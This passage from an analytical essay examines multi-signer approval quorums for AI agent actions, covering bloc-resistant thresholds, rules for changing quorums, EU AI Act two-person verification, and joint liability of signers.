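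A majority that always votes together has captured the quorum. This can happen without bribery or threats if the founder appoints two loyal colleagues to join them on a three-of-five quorum. Adding independent signers does not help if the threshold stays the same. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) gives an example in which two members of a two-of-three group share a source of error and can still approve a decision by themselves after a fourth, independent member joins. Requiring the two independent members to sign together would remove that shared source of error.

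The numbers needed to resist a bloc follow from two conditions. Let b be the size of the largest bloc, n the number of signers and k the threshold. The bloc can't approve anything alone if k is greater than b, and it can't prevent the others from acting if n − b is at least k. Both can hold only if

n ≥ 2b + 1.

A three-of-five quorum can therefore withstand a bloc of two. If the founder controls three votes, including her own, the firm needs at least seven signers and a threshold of four. It would be easier to stop her from appointing all the signers. The employees could choose one signer and the firm's bank another, both for fixed terms, and the founder could not dismiss either.

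Ruan and Zhang size the Override Panel with the same formula, so a panel of five can withstand two dishonest members. Each adjudicator deposits a share of the mission's value, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough adjudicators to corrupt the panel would cost 67% to 80% of that value. They consider such bribery irrational, but someone who could steal the entire value would still make a profit of 20% to 33% of it. They concede that the design has no defence left if the panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

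### Changing the quorum itself

A high threshold gives no protection if a smaller group can change the rules. The Accountability Proof Block's register of signers had this weakness. Changing a threshold must therefore require at least as many signatures as the highest threshold being protected, so the table of rules above requires four signatures to change the signers or the thresholds, one more than the original root document did.

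AgentCity is unclear about how many adjudicators must sign a change to the approval threshold for joint missions. The threshold is an adjustable setting, and the standard procedure for changing settings calls for "an adjudicator signature", but elsewhere the paper sets a quorum of at least five for the panel. If one signature is enough, a single adjudicator could lower the threshold for five organisations from four approvals to one.

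A very high threshold also creates problems. Under the earlier assumptions about absent signers, a four-of-five rule fails about 8% of the time, though most changes to the list can wait a day. More seriously, two hostile signers can block their own removal, since only three honest ones remain. AgentCity has the same weakness because punishing an adjudicator takes two-thirds of the panel, or four out of five.

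The manufacturer could exclude the accused signer from the vote and let three of the other four remove him. The two hostile signers could then no longer protect each other, but any three signers could take over the root by removing one opponent with three votes out of four, then the other with all three remaining votes. No threshold makes it easy to remove a bad minority without also letting a bad majority remove a good one. Allowing only one removal a year, with a successor chosen by someone outside the group, would slow a takeover enough for the minority to go to court or warn the firm's partners.

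### What the law requires of two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires two people to confirm an AI system's result in one case, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Whoever uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as the fingerprint reader on a signer's phone.

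The two-person check is not required for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the most likely uses of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

The rule does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the group that includes remote biometric identification, the duties now start on 2 December 2027.

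The Act requires less independence between the two verifiers than a well-designed quorum would. Its recitals allow both people to work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. But Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result, and a plain threshold signature wouldn't identify them.

Article 14(5) shows that the EU's legislators saw no conflict between human oversight and joint approval. However, it doesn't govern purchasing agents, and it doesn't divide the blame if both people confirm the wrong match.

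### Shared or diluted responsibility

Joint signatures were common in business long before AI agents. A Swiss company, for example, can record in the commercial register that a director may bind the company only together with another signatory. Trading partners can look this up, just as the supplier's verifier can read the quorum in a root document.

When authorised signers approve an order, the supplier will normally look to the manufacturer for payment, however many people signed. The signers' personal liability matters when they have broken their own duties, for instance by approving a payment they knew was fraudulent. In many legal systems, people who jointly cause the same loss are each liable to the victim for all of it, so adding signers doesn't reduce the amount a victim can claim from each. A victim who lost €300,000 could claim the full amount from any one of three liable signers,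 who would then have to recover the others' shares from them.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that managers who had jointly decided not to recall a leather spray that was making customers ill could not escape liability by claiming that their colleagues would have outvoted them. Each had to do what he reasonably could to bring about the recall. By the same reasoning, the third person to approve a dangerous agent couldn't escape liability by arguing that two others had already signed, though courts would still have to apply the principle to agents and to each country's law.

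Responsibility can become diluted in other ways. Each signer's fault must be proved separately, and a signer who checked a false display with reasonable care may have done nothing wrong. If all three were deceived like this, perhaps none is personally liable. This gives some support to the argument that only one person can be accountable, but a sole signer who was equally deceived would have the same defence.

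Under both AgentCity and the Agentic Risk Standard, someone other than the people who approved the action pays when it goes wrong. In AgentCity, an agent's owner loses a deposit if the agent misbehaves. Under the standard, the underwriter compensates the customer for the losses the policy covers. A victim may get paid sooner this way than by suing three signers, but a signer who approves recklessly may lose nothing unless the firm has its own penalties. The manufacturer could state in the signers' contracts what each must check, and dismiss those who approve without checking.

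Fair treatment also depends on a record of who refused. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) draws on parliamentary procedure, among other sources, to list what governed groups of agents need. Parliamentary procedure includes quorums, votes, recorded dissent and ways to escalate a dispute. The paper argues that the main protocols for communication between agents cannot express such needs. Most signing systems have a similar gap because they record approvals but not refusals. If the finance director rejects a fraudulent order and three colleagues approve it, the log doesn't show whether he refused or was away. A signed, dated refusal with his reasons would protect him in court and might make the next signer look at the order again.
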